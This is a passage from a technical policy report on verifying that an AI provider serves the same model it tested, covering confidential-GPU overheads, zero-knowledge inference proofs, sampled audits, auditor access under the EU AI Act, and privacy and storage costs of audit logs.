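The protection appears to slow models only modestly. Cai and colleagues served Llama-3-8B from a single H100 GPU with and without it. Throughput fell by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use. The wait for the first token rose by 9% and 16% respectively. Another study, cited by *IMMACULATE*, found an overhead of about 20% on the same type of GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for the whole attestation procedure on a newer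 H200.

How much protected mode slows a GPU depends on the workload. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) summarises experience with NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, as showing that heavy calculation runs at near-normal speed but moving data is slower. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found data transfer between the processor and the GPU was an important source of delay, and other work in which switching between models took longer in protected mode. A provider that keeps one large model loaded should therefore lose less speed than one that constantly swaps models.

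Large models need several GPUs, which complicates the guarantee. On Hopper, a provider had to assign a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. Blackwell can divide a group into protected partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, but the host still controls the network that connects them. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, the customer can verify that the GPUs are in protected mode and that the network appears healthy from inside the virtual machine.

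Trusted hardware also requires the auditor to trust that Intel and NVIDIA designed the chips correctly and that nobody can extract the signing keys. This is a bigger assumption in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because the company under audit may own the machines and have unlimited physical access to them. Many providers also use other chips. *IMMACULATE* points out that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia and Huawei's Ascend would need costly changes to offer the same protection.

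### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The provider proves that a response follows from a prompt and a committed set of weights, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

These proofs are still extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 986 seconds to make the commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. (Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof.) Both papers multiply these figures by 2,000 tokens to get about 23 days and 18 days, respectively, for a single response. *TensorCommitments* (2026) says existing proofs take minutes per query, and proposes commitments to the model's internal states that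 require less computation.

The estimate of several weeks is probably too high for an audit, because the response already exists and the model can process all its tokens in one pass. Lim and Yong found that proving time depends mainly on the number of weights. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, though real conversations are far longer.

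Lim and Yong also reduce the computation needed by proving only part of the calculation. The provider divides it into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass between them, and a random draw determines which chunks to prove. They divided Llama-2-70B's calculation into 163 chunks and proved five: the two that connect to the prompt and the answer, and three chosen at random. Producing the proof took 1,259 seconds on a machine with two terabytes of memory, and checking it took 46 seconds.

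With so few chunks, a proof is weak evidence about any single response. If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is wrong, the draw has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. Reaching a 95% chance of finding it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. A substitute with entirely different weights would make far more than one chunk wrong and be much easier to catch.

A more basic problem for safety claims is that the proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, not to the usual version. In a test on 334,705 positions of text, the two versions gave the same most likely next token about 85% of the time. By the standard proposed in the previous section, the whole-number version would be a new configuration, and the developer would have to run the safety tests on it before the proof could support any claim about tested behaviour. The prototype is also not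 zero-knowledge, so its proofs may reveal information about the weights, and the researchers used test parameters that would not be secure in practice.

*IMMACULATE* avoids whole-number arithmetic by proving how far the provider's token scores were from those of the full-precision model. Recording the data reduced the provider's throughput by at most 1%. The abstract says the framework works without trusted hardware, but the prototype produces its proofs inside a protected Intel processor, so its measurements do not show the overhead of a purely cryptographic version. Even with this hardware, proving a response took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it. Proving only a sample of responses keeps the total work small. At 400 times, proving 59 responses takes as long as generating about 24,000, which is roughly 0.2% of the daily traffic of a service with ten million requests a day.

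### What access auditors have

These methods help an auditor only if the provider takes part. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation, transparency and monitoring for general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Abraham and Bucknall observe that such rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining when the developer must disclose it or repeat its evaluations. They also find that current obligations focus on the weights, although many changes happen in the system prompt, filters or routing.

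In their view, such frameworks assume that outsiders can link the tested model to the deployed one, but their review found that public documents do not make this possible. Requiring a company to monitor a deployed model does little to solve this problem if the regulator has to rely on the company to identify the model.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure: a change in capabilities, a measurable drift in behaviour, and a change to a component. Hashes would make the third trigger easy to enforce, because any new hash in the log would show that a component had changed. They also propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest, since many companies' terms discourage such testing.

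The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 would be well placed to run such an audit, if the terms of their access allowed it. Someone working inside the company could watch the evaluators compute the hash, and could then receive each day's commitment, supply the random number for the draw and supervise the recomputation. To convince outsiders, this person should be free to publish a failed result without the company's permission.

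### Confidentiality, privacy and cost

The auditor does not need a copy of the weights, because a custodian can hold them sealed and run the recomputation, or the developer can run it on trusted hardware under the auditor's control. This addresses what is likely to be a developer's first objection, that the weights are its most valuable property.

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes another option, which uses OpenMined's own software. The owner loads the model and its logs onto a server and gives the auditor fake data with the same structure. The auditor uses the fake data to write a program and submits it to the owner. If the owner approves the program, it runs on the real data, and only the approved answer leaves the server. The United States government already gives researchers access to confidential statistics in a similar way. The researchers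 work at secure sites, and staff review their projects before releasing any results.

This protects the owner well, but it was not designed to catch an owner who lies. The owner chooses which model and logs to load and can reject any program. An identity audit would therefore have to combine it with the earlier steps, with the program first checking the weights against the published hash and the log against the published commitment. The owner should approve the program before the draw and have no right to withdraw approval afterwards.

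User privacy is a more serious objection, because the log contains people's conversations. An audit of 59 or even 299 requests would open only a tiny fraction of the log, but the users who sent those requests have not agreed to let a stranger read them. A program on trusted hardware could recompute each drawn response and release only the number of mismatches, so the auditor would not have to read the conversations. If a request fails, the auditor can investigate the settings and the server first, and ask the user for permission before looking at the text.

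Privacy also requires companies to delete conversations. A commitment remains valid after the text is deleted, but nobody can then recompute the request. Frequent audits solve most of this problem, since a company that keeps logs for 30 days can complete a daily or weekly audit before deleting anything. *IMMACULATE* similarly lets the provider erase its records after a fixed period if nobody has requested an audit.

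The storage needed for records depends on the method. *IMMACULATE* needs up to about one kilobyte per token. At ten million responses a day with 500 tokens each, that is up to five terabytes a day, or 150 terabytes over 30 days. TOPLOC's fingerprints take about eight bytes per token, or 40 gigabytes a day, and a random seed for each request takes almost no space. A large developer could easily store the smaller amounts. The engineering is harder, because a provider with several kinds of chip and its own serving software would have to record seeds, prompts and settings consistently across all of them. A developer could start with its most capable model on one platform and limit its public claim to the traffic the log covers.
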